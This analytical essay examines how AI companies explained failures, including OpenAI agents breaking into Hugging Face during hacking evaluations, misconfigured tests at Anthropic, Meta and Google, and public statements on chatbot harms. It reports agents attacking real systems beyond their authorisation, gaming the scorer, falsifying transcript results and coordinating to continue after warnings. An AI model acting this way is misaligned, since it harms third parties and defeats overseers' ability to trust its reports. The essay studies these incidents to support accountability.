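| 4–5 July | A server outage, then evidence that agents had gained administrator control | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |

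On 8 July the agents built a new message board and reached the internet again.

OpenAI says the importance of the messages "was not apparent" to the leaders responsible. This is plausible, since somebody at Microsoft's support forum had likewise read about Sydney's insults months before the launch without the right people hearing of it. But OpenAI's on-call staff also investigated, identified the test responsible and let it continue. OpenAI does not explain why or name anyone, so outsiders cannot tell whether these employees broke a rule or followed a bad one.

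Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on these missed warnings. OpenAI published two accounts on the same day that differ in how much they concede. Its technical report says only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), admits a failure by saying that they "should have".

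OpenAI also admitted in the blog post that it already had software that reads models' chains of thought and raises an alarm, but had not run it on the tests involved. It estimated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

In July OpenAI said it had deliberately left deployment safeguards off to measure the models' full abilities. That is a good reason to disable a filter that makes a model refuse to hack, since the filter would lower the model's score, but a poor reason to go without monitoring, which would not.

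#### Whether the combination was rare

The technical report calls the break-in "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The events were impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a long time, and messages that drew agents away from their assignments. OpenAI's own evidence undermines much of this rare-case explanation.

Many ExploitGym tasks were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. Agents had been sending each other messages since May, and OpenAI found that the serious kinds became more frequent as training went on. Companies want agents to keep trying for a long time, and OpenAI had allowed some of these agents far more reasoning than its customers get.

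Each contributing factor was therefore ordinary in OpenAI's research environment by July, and two had already occurred together in June. The result, a break-in on this scale at another company, was rare. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* adds some evidence from outside OpenAI, reporting that the UK government's AI Security Institute caught all five frontier models it tested trying to cheat on cyber evaluations, in 8% to 14% of runs. About half of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs included an attack on a system other than the intended target.

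### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI invited two outside groups to examine the agents' behaviour: METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI. In the groups' joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. The research prototype accounted for roughly 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest.

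The investigators disagreed with OpenAI's first account of the motive. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, so most of them did not need to steal answers. They had concluded from a published paper about ExploitGym that the automated scorer would also check how they got the flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked so they could trick it.

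The agents spent days breaking into another company to get around this check, but OpenAI's version of the test did not include it. An agent could have passed by submitting its generated flag.

By August OpenAI partly agreed, saying in a blog post that most of the agents already had the correct flag and kept going because of the scorer. But the post also calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident, and the technical report still describes the models as trying to steal solutions from Hugging Face. That explanation has some truth, because the agents did not all have the same aim, but Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the joint findings lists the search for particular solutions among the less common reasons for joining in.

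OpenAI can guard against stolen answers by restricting access to them, but these agents also tried to falsify the record of what they had done, which OpenAI would need in order to notice any cheating at all. At least 20% of the agents studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of transcripts contained a command whose displayed result was false. The false results that the investigators found were all small, obvious experiments. The agents seem to have aimed them at the automated scorer and only rarely tried to deceive people.

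Fortune (2026) had given a gentler account in July. It wrote in a heading that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", and reported a Hugging Face employee's view that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The transcripts published in August make the heading hard to defend. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then weighed this against its goal. A second agent stopped because its task did not cover real systems, but resumed when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

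A few agents refused to take part, one because the activity was "clearly unethical". But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. The refusals show that the same kind of model could recognise the problem and stop, so it is reasonable to treat the others' conduct as a fault in its own right, as OpenAI did. It called the behaviour misaligned, meaning that the models pursued something other than what it had intended. According to CyberScoop's summary, OpenAI concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

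### What the investigators could not examine

The two reports are harder to compare on responsibility, because OpenAI and the investigators had agreed not to cover most of the subject. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation, its plans for repair, and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI also set the period covered, which left out the message boards in May and the attack on its own network after 13 July.

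The joint report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but not of what OpenAI's managers should have done. Nguyen et al. had this kind of inquiry in mind when they warned that studying a model's behaviour could help a company's defence. OpenAI also requested an extra question, on whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed. The question was fair and the answer was yes, but it draws attention to a test that other people had designed.

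OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it removed some details of how the prototype was trained and used. Outsiders would need those details to judge whether another model might do the same. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They accepted no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free computing on OpenAI's models.

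The researchers also wrote, with unusual frankness, that wanting companies to keep inviting outsiders in had affected their judgement calls about drafting and redaction, although they stood by their conclusions. Another weakness was that the AI agents that did much of their analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and the researchers could not rule out that it had lied to them.

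OpenAI deserves credit for the access it did allow. It first offered the investigators two days on its premises, then invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, and gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the original chains of thought. Nobody outside xAI has had comparable material on who changed Grok's instructions. Forlini found some things still missing from OpenAI's own report, including the exact prompt it had given the agents. The investigators say only that OpenAI instructed the agents to use one specified weakness and warned them that any other route would fail.

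On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR called for such inquiries to become routine. It proposed, The Decoder reported, that companies log every incident of this kind and ideally let independent researchers investigate the worst, including how the model's motives arose in training. OpenAI kept that question out of scope.

### Misconfigured tests at four companies

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models had been taking hacking tests run with Irregular, an outside company. The prompt described Claude's environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were online. Anthropic attributed this to "a misunderstanding between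 us and our evaluation partner", and elsewhere in the post to a misconfiguration.

Other companies soon gave similar explanations. OpenAI disclosed that in one of Irregular's tests, separate from the Hugging Face attack, the made-up target had the same name as a real website, which its model then attacked. OpenAI blamed "a testing-environment misconfiguration" (quoted in Willison 2026). Meta confirmed on 5 August, after The Information reported it, that its Muse Spark model had hacked another company. Its spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular, an independent testing company Meta uses" (quoted in Willison 2026). In September, also after a press report, Google confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May during a test run by Irregular (Willison 2026).

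The companies divided the blame differently, both between themselves and Irregular and between people and the model.

| Statement | Who made the mistake | How it treats the model's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on Hugging Face | OpenAI, in its safeguards and its response to warnings | Misaligned |
| Anthropic | Anthropic and Irregular together | Mostly a reasonable mistake, with one model falling short |
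| OpenAI on Irregular's test | Whoever set up the environment, which Irregular was running | The model mistook a real site for a simulated one |
| Meta | Irregular | Described only in outline |

Meta's explanation is the simplest. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called the company's statement "very brief and vague". An unnamed source told Mann, who wrote *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, that the model had also changed the victim's internal systems. Even if Irregular, the contractor, made the only configuration error, Meta had chosen Irregular and given it a model that could hack a company. Benoit objected that Exxon had hired the captain it blamed, and the same objection applies when a company blames a contractor.

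Irregular told the BBC that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that others had already disclosed, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*. Irregular may have meant to reassure people that there was no new fault. Its statement also means that several of the world's richest technology companies relied on the same faulty environment, and none is known to have noticed before Anthropic looked in July. An internet connection is one of the easier things to test for. Anthropic admitted that checking the connections beforehand, or watching the logs as the tests ran, would have helped reveal the problem.

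Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* called for the field to discuss standards for internet access during tests. A company that has just made a mistake benefits from describing it as everyone's problem, though the field may need such standards. One security executive told The Record that the post was "full of excuses". A professor interviewed for the same article objected to Irregular's statement that it had no evidence that any customer's systems had been breached. Irregular's customers are the AI companies, so the statement was probably true but did not cover the organisations that the models had hacked.

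#### Testing the misconfiguration explanation

The models reached the internet because of the misconfiguration. If Irregular's machines had been offline, none of these attacks could have happened, and in Anthropic's cases the models did not have to break out of anything. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) likewise distinguishes the Meta and Anthropic cases from the one at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown flaw to get online.

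What the models did next needs a further explanation. Anthropic's three incidents are helpful here because all three models were told that they were offline when they were not, and yet they behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four separate runs. Each time it eventually recognised that the system was real, and each time it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it. Early on it had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated.
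- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company. It stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

Recognising a real target made a difference to the research model, so the configuration cannot be the whole cause. Part of the explanation must lie in how the other models weighed the same kind of evidence. Six runs are too few to support a further conclusion, and each model was working on a different exercise.

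Anthropic judged overall that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and instructions.) Anthropic's argument is good for Mythos 5 and the research model, because the company had told them that nothing outside the exercise existed and then asked them to attack what they found. The argument is much weaker for Opus 4.7, which continued after it had stopped believing that nothing outside the exercise existed. In two of the four runs, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise, but it had no permission to attack a real company.

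Anthropic did criticise one model, Mythos 5. It wrote that the lengths to which the model had gone fell "short of ideal behavior" and promised more training. It also conceded that Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had been clear about which systems were in scope. Anthropic wrote it, so it cannot blame Irregular for the prompt's lack of clarity.

Two other parts of the post are less persuasive. Anthropic noted that its newest model was the one that stopped, which is a form of the old-version explanation, though it warned readers not to conclude much from this. It also reported finding only six bad runs among 141,006. The more useful comparison is with the number of runs in which Claude had an internet connection and came across a real system, which Anthropic did not give.

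It ended by listing how its incidents differed from OpenAI's. Benoit calls this differentiation, in which an organisation makes its act look less bad by comparing it with a worse one. The differences were real, but the organisations whose passwords Claude had taken may not have cared much whether it had forced its way out or used an existing opening.

Anthropic said it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a good attitude for engineers, who want people to report mistakes without fear, but the words "as if" mean it is not quite an acceptance of responsibility.

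### Delay in the Australian Medicare case

Telling an organisation about a break-in is useful to it only if it still has time to change its passwords, look for damage and warn the people whose records it holds. Three cases show how much the delay in telling victims can vary.

| Case in 2026 | Access | Developer aware | Victim told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 10–13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
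| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July | 27 July, though Anthropic could not reach one of them |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June | August | 10 September |

In June, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company learned of this in August. It told the Australian government on 10 September, and on 6 October it admitted that this had not been good enough.

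OpenAI waited between 10 and 40 days to give notice, depending on which day in August it found out. It had notified Hugging Face in less than a day, and Anthropic had taken three days. A company can send a short warning before it knows everything, though it might reasonably need more time to confirm what its agents did, particularly when it has millions of log entries to search. OpenAI sent such a warning in July, when it contacted Hugging Face about the credentials it had found and learned only afterwards how the two investigations were connected.

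In an August blog post, OpenAI also explained how it would handle such incidents better. Its plan included clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run. People responding to a severe alert would have to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. These rules would limit the damage while an agent is still running. The post set no deadline for telling an outside organisation that an agent had already been in its systems, the step that went wrong with Medicare.

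### Why companies disclosed more about agents

The statements about agents contain more dates, causes and admissions than almost anything AI companies published about chatbots. OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face incident "should never have occurred". It also paused some training of its latest models, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts.

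A pause disrupts a company more than an apology does, so it is better evidence that managers were worried. But the companies paused internal research, while customers could keep using their products. OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.6 Sol, arguing that the public version has safeguards that the tested one lacked. OpenAI's own measurements give that argument some support. When it repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold.

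AI laboratories have become more open about these incidents partly because no user was involved. OpenAI's own staff had started the test, and the company could not say that anyone had tricked its agents or broken its terms. When a contractor was involved, Meta blamed the contractor.

Hugging Face was also better able to investigate than earlier victims had been. Sewell Setzer's mother had to sue to find out what Character.AI knew. Hugging Face had logs of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder, including the address of an OpenAI server, as well as specialists who could read them and a blog widely read in the industry. If OpenAI had stayed silent, Hugging Face or the police might well have identified the company, so its prompt confession is weak evidence of candour.

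Anthropic's disclosure is stronger evidence. The two organisations it reached had noticed nothing, and it told the public within a week of finding the incidents. Anthropic may have feared that the story would come out through Irregular, and it could expect a favourable comparison with OpenAI. But Meta and Google, which had similar incidents with the same contractor, confirmed them only when reporters already had the story. All three faced much the same public pressure that summer, so some of the difference is probably due to what each company chose to do.

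The Medicare case suggests that how soon OpenAI tells a victim about an incident depends less on the victim's power than on whether the victim already knows. A national government can do far more to OpenAI than Hugging Face can, yet the government waited longer to hear. Hugging Face had already announced the attack when OpenAI came forward.

Legal duties seem to have played a smaller part, since no rule required OpenAI to let in METR and Redwood. The prospect of future laws may have mattered more, since a company that investigates itself thoroughly can argue that it needs less supervision. Openness was also legally risky, and several American states have since cited OpenAI's admissions in their lawsuits.

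Disclosing these incidents also had a commercial side. In its first statement, OpenAI described "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and invited security teams to apply for access to its models. Admitting that an agent outwitted skilled engineers is embarrassing, but it also shows customers how capable the agent is. That may make such an incident easier to publish than one in which a chatbot encouraged a teenager to die, where an admission can only harm the company.

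## Which explanations recur and what they leave out

In the cases so far, companies have blamed long sessions, jailbreaks, a rogue employee, violations of the terms of use and misconfigured tests, or have said that the failure was rare or came from an old version. A suspicious reader can find these seven explanations almost anywhere.

The table below therefore marks an explanation as present only if the company, in its own words, attributed the cause or the responsibility to it. Statements by the company's executives, spokespeople and lawyers count as its own words, but those by reporters, plaintiffs or a chatbot asked to explain itself do not. Rarity and age are not causes, so those explanations count when the company offered them as part of its response to a failure.

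The rule excludes some statements that resemble these explanations. Character.AI's claim that a user had rewritten the chatbot's replies does not count as a jailbreak explanation. Microsoft's spokesperson said that Sydney was based on earlier models but did not blame those models for the insults, so that statement is also excluded. A figure given without comment, such as Anthropic's six bad runs among 141,006, does not count as a claim that the failure was rare.

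| Case | Which of the seven | Forum | Wait for an explanation | Revised later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing's hostile replies, 2023 | Long-session, jailbreak, rare-case | Company blog, interviews | About a week from launch | Yes, down to long sessions alone |
| Character.AI and Sewell Setzer, 2024 | None (the user edited replies; free speech) | Post on X, interviews, court motion | Eight months from the death, days from the lawsuit | No |
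| Grok told to ignore critics, February 2025 | Rogue-employee | Co-founder's posts on X | Days | No |
| ChatGPT's flattery, April 2025 | None (training changes, a launch decision) | Company blog | Days | Yes, with a fuller account |
| Grok on "white genocide", May 2025 | Rogue-employee, by implication | Company post on X | More than a day | No |
| Grok's antisemitism, July 2025 | Jailbreak at first, then none (faulty code) | Posts by Musk and xAI | Four days for the full account | Yes |
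| Replit's deleted database, July 2025 | None (the agent's access) | Chief executive's statement | Days | No |
| Adam Raine, OpenAI's public account, August 2025 | Long-session | Company blog, spokesperson | Four months from the death, same day as the lawsuit | Yes, in court |
| Adam Raine, OpenAI's court answer, November 2025 | Terms-violation, jailbreak | Court filing | Three months from the lawsuit | No |
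| Grok's sexualised images, January 2026 | Jailbreak | Posts by X and Musk | Nearly a week | Yes, from users' requests to hacking |
| Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 | None (the threshold for telling police) | Press statement, letter to a minister | Weeks from the attack | No, though OpenAI had changed the threshold |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Rare-case | Company blog, technical report | A day after OpenAI identified its agents | Yes, on motive and missed warnings |
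| Tests run with Irregular, 2026 (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta) | Misconfiguration | Company blog, spokespeople | Six days from discovery at Anthropic; after a press report at Meta | No |
| Bowen Wan, October 2026 | Old-version | Press statement | Eight months from the death | No |

### How far the explanations really recur

The jailbreak explanation is the most common, appearing in four of the 14 rows and at three companies. Most of the other repeated explanations are less independent than they look, and some may recur because companies share suppliers. Both explanations that blamed a rogue employee came from xAI. Microsoft and OpenAI each blamed long sessions, but Bing's chatbot ran on OpenAI's technology, so both may have been describing the same weakness. Three companies blamed a misconfiguration, and all three had worked with the same contractor.

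A company's claims also depend on where it makes them. OpenAI said only in court that Adam Raine had broken its terms, and left the accusation out of the blog post it published that day. xAI told the public about unapproved edits in posts on X, where it could be brief and nobody could require it to produce the access log.

The delays correlate more closely with publicity than with harm. Companies usually explained publicly visible failures within days, but when a user died after private conversations, the company said nothing publicly until the family sued four to eight months later. The companies may not have known about these deaths before the lawsuits. Anthropic is the clearest exception, since it explained break-ins that the two victims it reached had not noticed.

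Companies revised six of the 14 accounts, and not always in their own favour. In July 2025 xAI first said that users could manipulate Grok too easily, then blamed its own code. In August 2026 OpenAI conceded that it should have acted sooner on warnings about its agents. In the Raine case, however, OpenAI first cited its own weak safeguards and later the boy's conduct. An outside investigation accompanied OpenAI's August revision and a lawsuit prompted its revision in the Raine case, which may explain why it accepted more blame in one and less in the other, but six revisions are too few to establish a rule.

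### Google's claims of rarity in 2024

The rare-case explanation appears in only two rows, both for statements Google made in 2024. These statements are useful because the failures were simple enough for outsiders to check.

In mid-May 2024, Google began showing everyone in the United States AI Overviews, which are machine-written summaries placed above ordinary search results. Users soon posted summaries that recommended putting non-toxic glue on pizza and eating a rock every day. A Google spokesperson said the examples were "generally very uncommon queries" and did not represent most people's experiences, according to Fortune (2024). The spokesperson also called them "isolated examples" and said Google had tested the feature extensively.

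The claim that the queries were unusual was true of some examples. Google pointed out in a longer post, *AI Overviews*, that practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and invited readers to check this on Google Trends. But Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* (2024) noted that plenty of the other queries were ordinary, such as how to make cheese stick to pizza, or questions about the race or religion of American presidents, which AI Overviews also got wrong.

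Calling a query uncommon also leaves out how many uncommon queries there are in total. If a million people each type a different odd question, every one of those queries is uncommon, but the search engine still has to handle a million of them. Google acknowledged in its post that nothing compares with having millions of people try a feature with many new searches, which is a good reason to expect uncommon queries.

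Google also said it had found a content policy violation on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced an AI Overview. That figure covers only content that was harmful, obscene or otherwise against the rules, so it could leave out errors such as getting a president's religion wrong. It also doesn't show how many people saw a bad answer, because a question that a million people asked counts the same as a question that one person asked. For ordinary errors, Google said only that the accuracy of AI Overviews was on par with that of featured snippets, an older feature that displays text from a web page. It gave no error rate for either feature.

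The critics' evidence also had weaknesses. The BBC's *Glue pizza and eat rocks* noted that nobody outside Google knew how many searches the feature got right, because people share funny mistakes more than correct answers. Google said a very large number of the screenshots were fake, including some on dangerous subjects such as smoking in pregnancy. Platformer agreed that many of the most popular ones were fake, but thought this hardly mattered because Google really had told people to eat rocks.

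Google's post was much more informative than its spokesperson's statement. Google explained that almost nothing on the web seriously discusses eating rocks, so the system had relied on a satirical article republished by a geological software company. Google had since made more than a dozen technical changes, including limits on satire and on advice from discussion forums, which show what was missing at launch. The rarity of the question doesn't explain why Google chose to put a summary above the results even when it had only satire to summarise. Google also complained of nonsensical searches that seemed designed to produce errors, which is a mild form of the jailbreak explanation.

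In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan that he was a burden on society and asked him to die. He had been using it for homework about the problems of ageing adults. CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* quotes Google as saying that large language models "can sometimes respond with non-sensical responses" and that this was an example. Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'* reports that Google also said on X that the reply appeared to be "an isolated incident specific to this conversation".

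In its statement to CBS, Google attributed the incident to the technology, which every Gemini user shares, but in its post on X it described the problem as limited to one conversation. Both explanations could be correct, because a general weakness can produce a shocking result very rarely. However, Google called the incident isolated while it was still investigating. Unlike Musk or OpenAI's lawyers, it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

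The student's family objected to the word "non-sensical". The message was coherent, and his sister worried about what it might do to someone who was alone and already considering self-harm. A company can accurately report that a bad answer is rare and still misdescribe its severity.

### Is it true, is it complete, and whom does it blame?

Whether an explanation is true, whether it is complete and whether it shifts responsibility are separate questions, and companies' explanations often do well on one and badly on another. Suppose a car's brakes fail in heavy rain and the manufacturer says that water got into them. This may be true, but it doesn't explain why the manufacturer sold a car whose brakes let water in. If the manufacturer adds that careful drivers stay at home when it rains, it has also begun to shift responsibility.

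The long-session explanation is mostly true but incomplete, since a session can run long only if the company allows it. Users wanted long sessions, which gave Microsoft a reason to allow them. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* (2023) reports a backlash on social media against the five-turn cap and quotes Microsoft's promise to "bring back longer chats". Session length doesn't explain why the company had offered unlimited conversation before its model could handle it. The explanation shifts more responsibility away from the company when it also mentions users who provoked the chatbot, as Microsoft's did and OpenAI's did not.

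Blaming a jailbreak shifts the most responsibility away from the company, because it places the cause entirely outside it. This explanation fits Roose, who did push Bing's chatbot, better than it fits the people who simply asked Grok to undress someone. Even when a user did jailbreak the chatbot, the explanation leaves out why the jailbreak worked.

Saying that a user violated the terms of service can be accurate without explaining the system's behavior. For example, whether a teenager had his parents' permission to use ChatGPT has no bearing on why it wrote what it did. This kind of explanation addresses only responsibility, so it fits in a court filing but would be out of place in a technical report.

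Outsiders can't tell whether xAI's rogue-employee explanation is true. If it is, it moves the blame from the managers to someone who can't reply without giving up their anonymity. The misconfiguration explanation is better supported, but it doesn't account for why a model kept attacking after recognising that its target was a real company. It shifted more responsibility away from Meta, which blamed only the contractor, than from Anthropic, which accepted part of the blame.

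Companies are often right when they say that a failure involved an old version or was rare, but neither explanation includes the cause. Neither helps the person who was harmed, but both make the failure seem less important to readers, who probably use a newer model and probably won't experience the same failure.

An explanation can reasonably stop at the last decision the company could have made differently with what it knew at the time. This answers a company that might object that the test is unfair because every cause has an earlier one. Microsoft did not need to understand why long sessions confused its model to limit their length at launch. Anthropic did not need a theory of how Claude treats evidence about its surroundings to check whether a test machine could reach the internet. By this standard, a complete explanation could be quite short, as long as it named the decision that exposed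 the product to the cause.

### What the statements seldom mention

Companies rarely discuss the timing of a release. Microsoft defended testing Bing in public but did not say why the test had to start when it did. Google said it had tested AI Overviews on some search traffic but did not explain why it then offered the feature to every American user. Platformer pointed out that Google could have begun with a few narrow categories.

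The companies also say little about what they trained a model to do. xAI denied that the underlying model caused Grok's antisemitism, and OpenAI excluded its agents' training from the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in.

No company in the table named its own interest in heavy use as a cause. OpenAI came closest when it admitted that it had trained GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, though training for approval is different from training to keep people chatting longer. When Character.AI limited minors to two hours a day before closing open-ended chat to them, it did not discuss how it might have gained from longer use.

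Earlier warnings usually become public through someone other than the company, as happened with the complaints from India about Sydney and the debate among OpenAI employees over the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account.

These omissions don't prove that the missing factors were the real causes. A company that speaks within days of an incident may not yet know what its training contributed, and its lawyers will advise it on what to disclose. Plaintiffs often allege that a company put engagement or speed ahead of safety, but most of those allegations have not reached a trial. Still, managers decide release dates, training goals and revenue targets, while the causes in the table mostly lie with lower-level staff, people outside the company or the AI system itself.

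OpenAI was an exception when it discussed both its training and its launch decision in its second post about flattery, and when it gave the dates of its staff's earlier warnings in its August 2026 report on the Hugging Face break-in. Replit's chief executive was another, because he blamed the access his company had given its agent. OpenAI's flattery post and Replit's statement are among the four rows with none of the seven explanations, perhaps because a company that admits a bad decision needs them less. But Character.AI's response to the Setzer case, in which the company admitted nothing, also has none of the seven.

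### How often companies respond at all

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often companies explain incidents, because famous failures attract questions. Researchers have tried to measure the rate using databases of hundreds or thousands of incidents, and their results seem to contradict each other.

Richards and colleagues (2025) studied 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and found a tagged response in 48 of them, or 5%. Xiao and colleagues (2025) found a public statement by the party responsible in 541 of 1,060 incidents in a different repository, or 51%.

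Most of the gap probably comes from what the researchers counted. The AI Incident Database defines a response as an official public reply from an organisation or person allegedly responsible, and the reply should be proactive and direct. Its editors began tagging responses only in 2023. Xiao and her colleagues counted any public statement, including a denial, a justification or a quotation given to a reporter. They also included statements from people who misuse AI tools, such as deepfake makers. AI companies made statements in 489 of the incidents, or 46%.

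Google's response to the AI Overviews errors shows how much the definition matters. Xiao and her colleagues would count the spokesperson's remark about uncommon queries, but under the stricter definition it is only an indirect acknowledgement, because reporters had to ask for it. Google's blog post would count under both definitions. A company that only answers reporters could therefore appear to respond often in one study and never in the other.

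Companies met the stricter definition in well under 5% of incidents. Richards and her co-authors read the 163 tagged reports on the 48 incidents and found that only five qualified. Most of the others recorded the reactions of victims, legislators and other bystanders, or remarks that journalists had obtained. The five reports cover at most five incidents, about half a percent of the total.

The 46% figure has weaknesses too. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, did most of the coding. It agreed with human coders 87% of the time on what action somebody had taken and 79% of the time on who took it. More importantly, a public statement doesn't have to give a cause, and one that said only "We take safety seriously" would probably count. The share of incidents that a company explained must be lower than 46%, and neither study measures it.

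Xiao and her colleagues found that companies changed a system's design in 109 incidents and paid compensation in 53. Companies made statements more than four times as often as they took either step.

A third study, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), matched 1,901 incidents to filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Listed companies must disclose risks in these filings that a reasonable investor would consider important, and a misleading statement can carry legal liability. Companies reported only 33 of the incidents (1.7%) in the filings. In another 23 cases (about 1%), a company revised its risk warnings to refer to the technology, product or harm involved. For example, Tesla named its Full Self-Driving feature in its warnings after a fatal crash.

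The other 97% shouldn't be treated as concealment, because a blog post doesn't count as a filing, and one absurd search result is unlikely to matter to an investor in a company as large as Google's parent, Alphabet. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as false answers and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a harm when somebody can make them pay for it. Similarly, Richards and her co-authors found tentative signs that organisations harmed by AI tended to get more substantial responses than individual users did.

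Gemini's message to the student is one of the incidents in the filings study. By the researchers' classification, Alphabet warned investors about that type of harm in its annual filings both before and after the incident. Google could still call the message isolated, because a general warning about a type of harm doesn't predict what will happen in a particular conversation. But readers of the post on X learned only that one conversation had gone wrong, not that the company had told investors it expected some such failures.

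The filings study omits most of the companies in the table, because OpenAI and Anthropic did not file with the regulator. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. All three studies also rely on databases built largely from news reports, which cover large companies and English-speaking countries more heavily.

The table has the same bias in a stronger form. Every company in it is American, and every incident attracted wide coverage, sometimes because the explanation was easy to mock. A dull, accurate account of a small failure would probably have attracted no attention. Independent findings about causes are also scarce, since only one of the 14 rows, the Hugging Face break-in, had an outside investigation of the system's behaviour, and that investigation was limited in scope.

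## How people judge these explanations

Companies presumably choose explanations they expect the public to accept. Researchers have tested this for only some of the seven explanations, usually by showing people a statement from an invented company after a fairly mild failure.

### Press coverage of 23 AI failures

In *“Rogue machines” and crisis communication*, Prahl and Goh (2021) reviewed 23 AI failures, what the companies said about them and how the media covered the result. They found that several strategies from existing crisis communication frameworks could work for AI failures, while others tended to fail.

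Prahl and Goh also identified a newer strategy, which they called "mirroring", in which a company takes advantage of uncertainty about who is accountable for an AI system. *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures* (Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues, 2025) uses the same term and describes the strategy as a kind of scapegoating, in which the company denies responsibility and says that the public misused the technology. The jailbreak explanation fits this description closely, as does Microsoft's claim in 2016 that a coordinated attack had corrupted Tay.

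A review of this kind can show that a strategy was associated with friendly coverage, but it can't easily show that the strategy caused it. A company that apologises for a minor translation error will probably get kinder headlines than one that denies responsibility for a fatal crash, and the severity of the harm may explain most of the difference. With 23 cases, researchers can't compare many strategies at each level of severity. The review also predates ChatGPT, and reporters may react differently from their readers.

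### Denial, excuse and apology after a biased hiring tool

In an experiment, everyone reads about the same failure, so differences in severity can't affect the comparison. For one such experiment, Sera Choi, then a doctoral student at Colorado State University, invented a company whose AI recruiting tool favoured male candidates. Each participant read one of three responses, in which the company denied the problem, said that the bias did not reflect its views, or apologised and promised changes.

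Choi's paper on this scenario won an industry research award in 2023. According to PR Daily's *The best way to respond to an AI crisis*, denial was the least effective response, and the apology and the excuse did not differ significantly. Choi concluded that "the act of acknowledgment itself is vital". The article gives no sample size or effect sizes, so it is unclear whether the apology and the excuse worked equally well or the study was too small to detect a difference.

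A year later, Choi (2024) reported a larger version of the study, with 532 American participants, in *The Role of Ethics of Care Messaging in AI Crisis Communication*. She recruited 656 people online and excluded the 124 who failed her attention checks. The company, now called Hexxa, again had a biased hiring tool. In the denial, Hexxa claimed that it had never used the tool to evaluate candidates, which is close to what Amazon said about a real tool in 2018. Participants rated Hexxa on seven-point scales before they learned of the bias and again after reading its response.

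| Hexxa's response | Reputation before | Reputation after | Willingness to recommend or praise it, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | 4.18 | 3.83 | 3.29 |
| Excuse | 4.05 | 4.15 | 3.50 |
| Apology | 4.02 | 5.02 | 4.61 |

This time the apology did clearly better than both alternatives. Reputation ratings were about 0.8 standard deviations higher after the apology than after the denial, a large effect for this kind of research, and about 0.6 higher than after the excuse. Denial and excuse did not differ significantly.

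Denial therefore came last in both studies, but the excuse tied with the apology in one and with denial in the other. Sample size is part of the problem. In the dissertation, the excuse scored about 0.2 of a standard deviation above denial, and a study needs over 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a gap that small. Choi had between 172 and 186 per group. A company can't tell from these results whether an excuse is safer than a denial.

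The apology's advantage is better established, but Choi's apology also included a promise to fix the problem, which may explain why readers favored it. In Benoit's terms, the experiment combined apology with corrective action, so it doesn't show how readers would have judged an apology alone.

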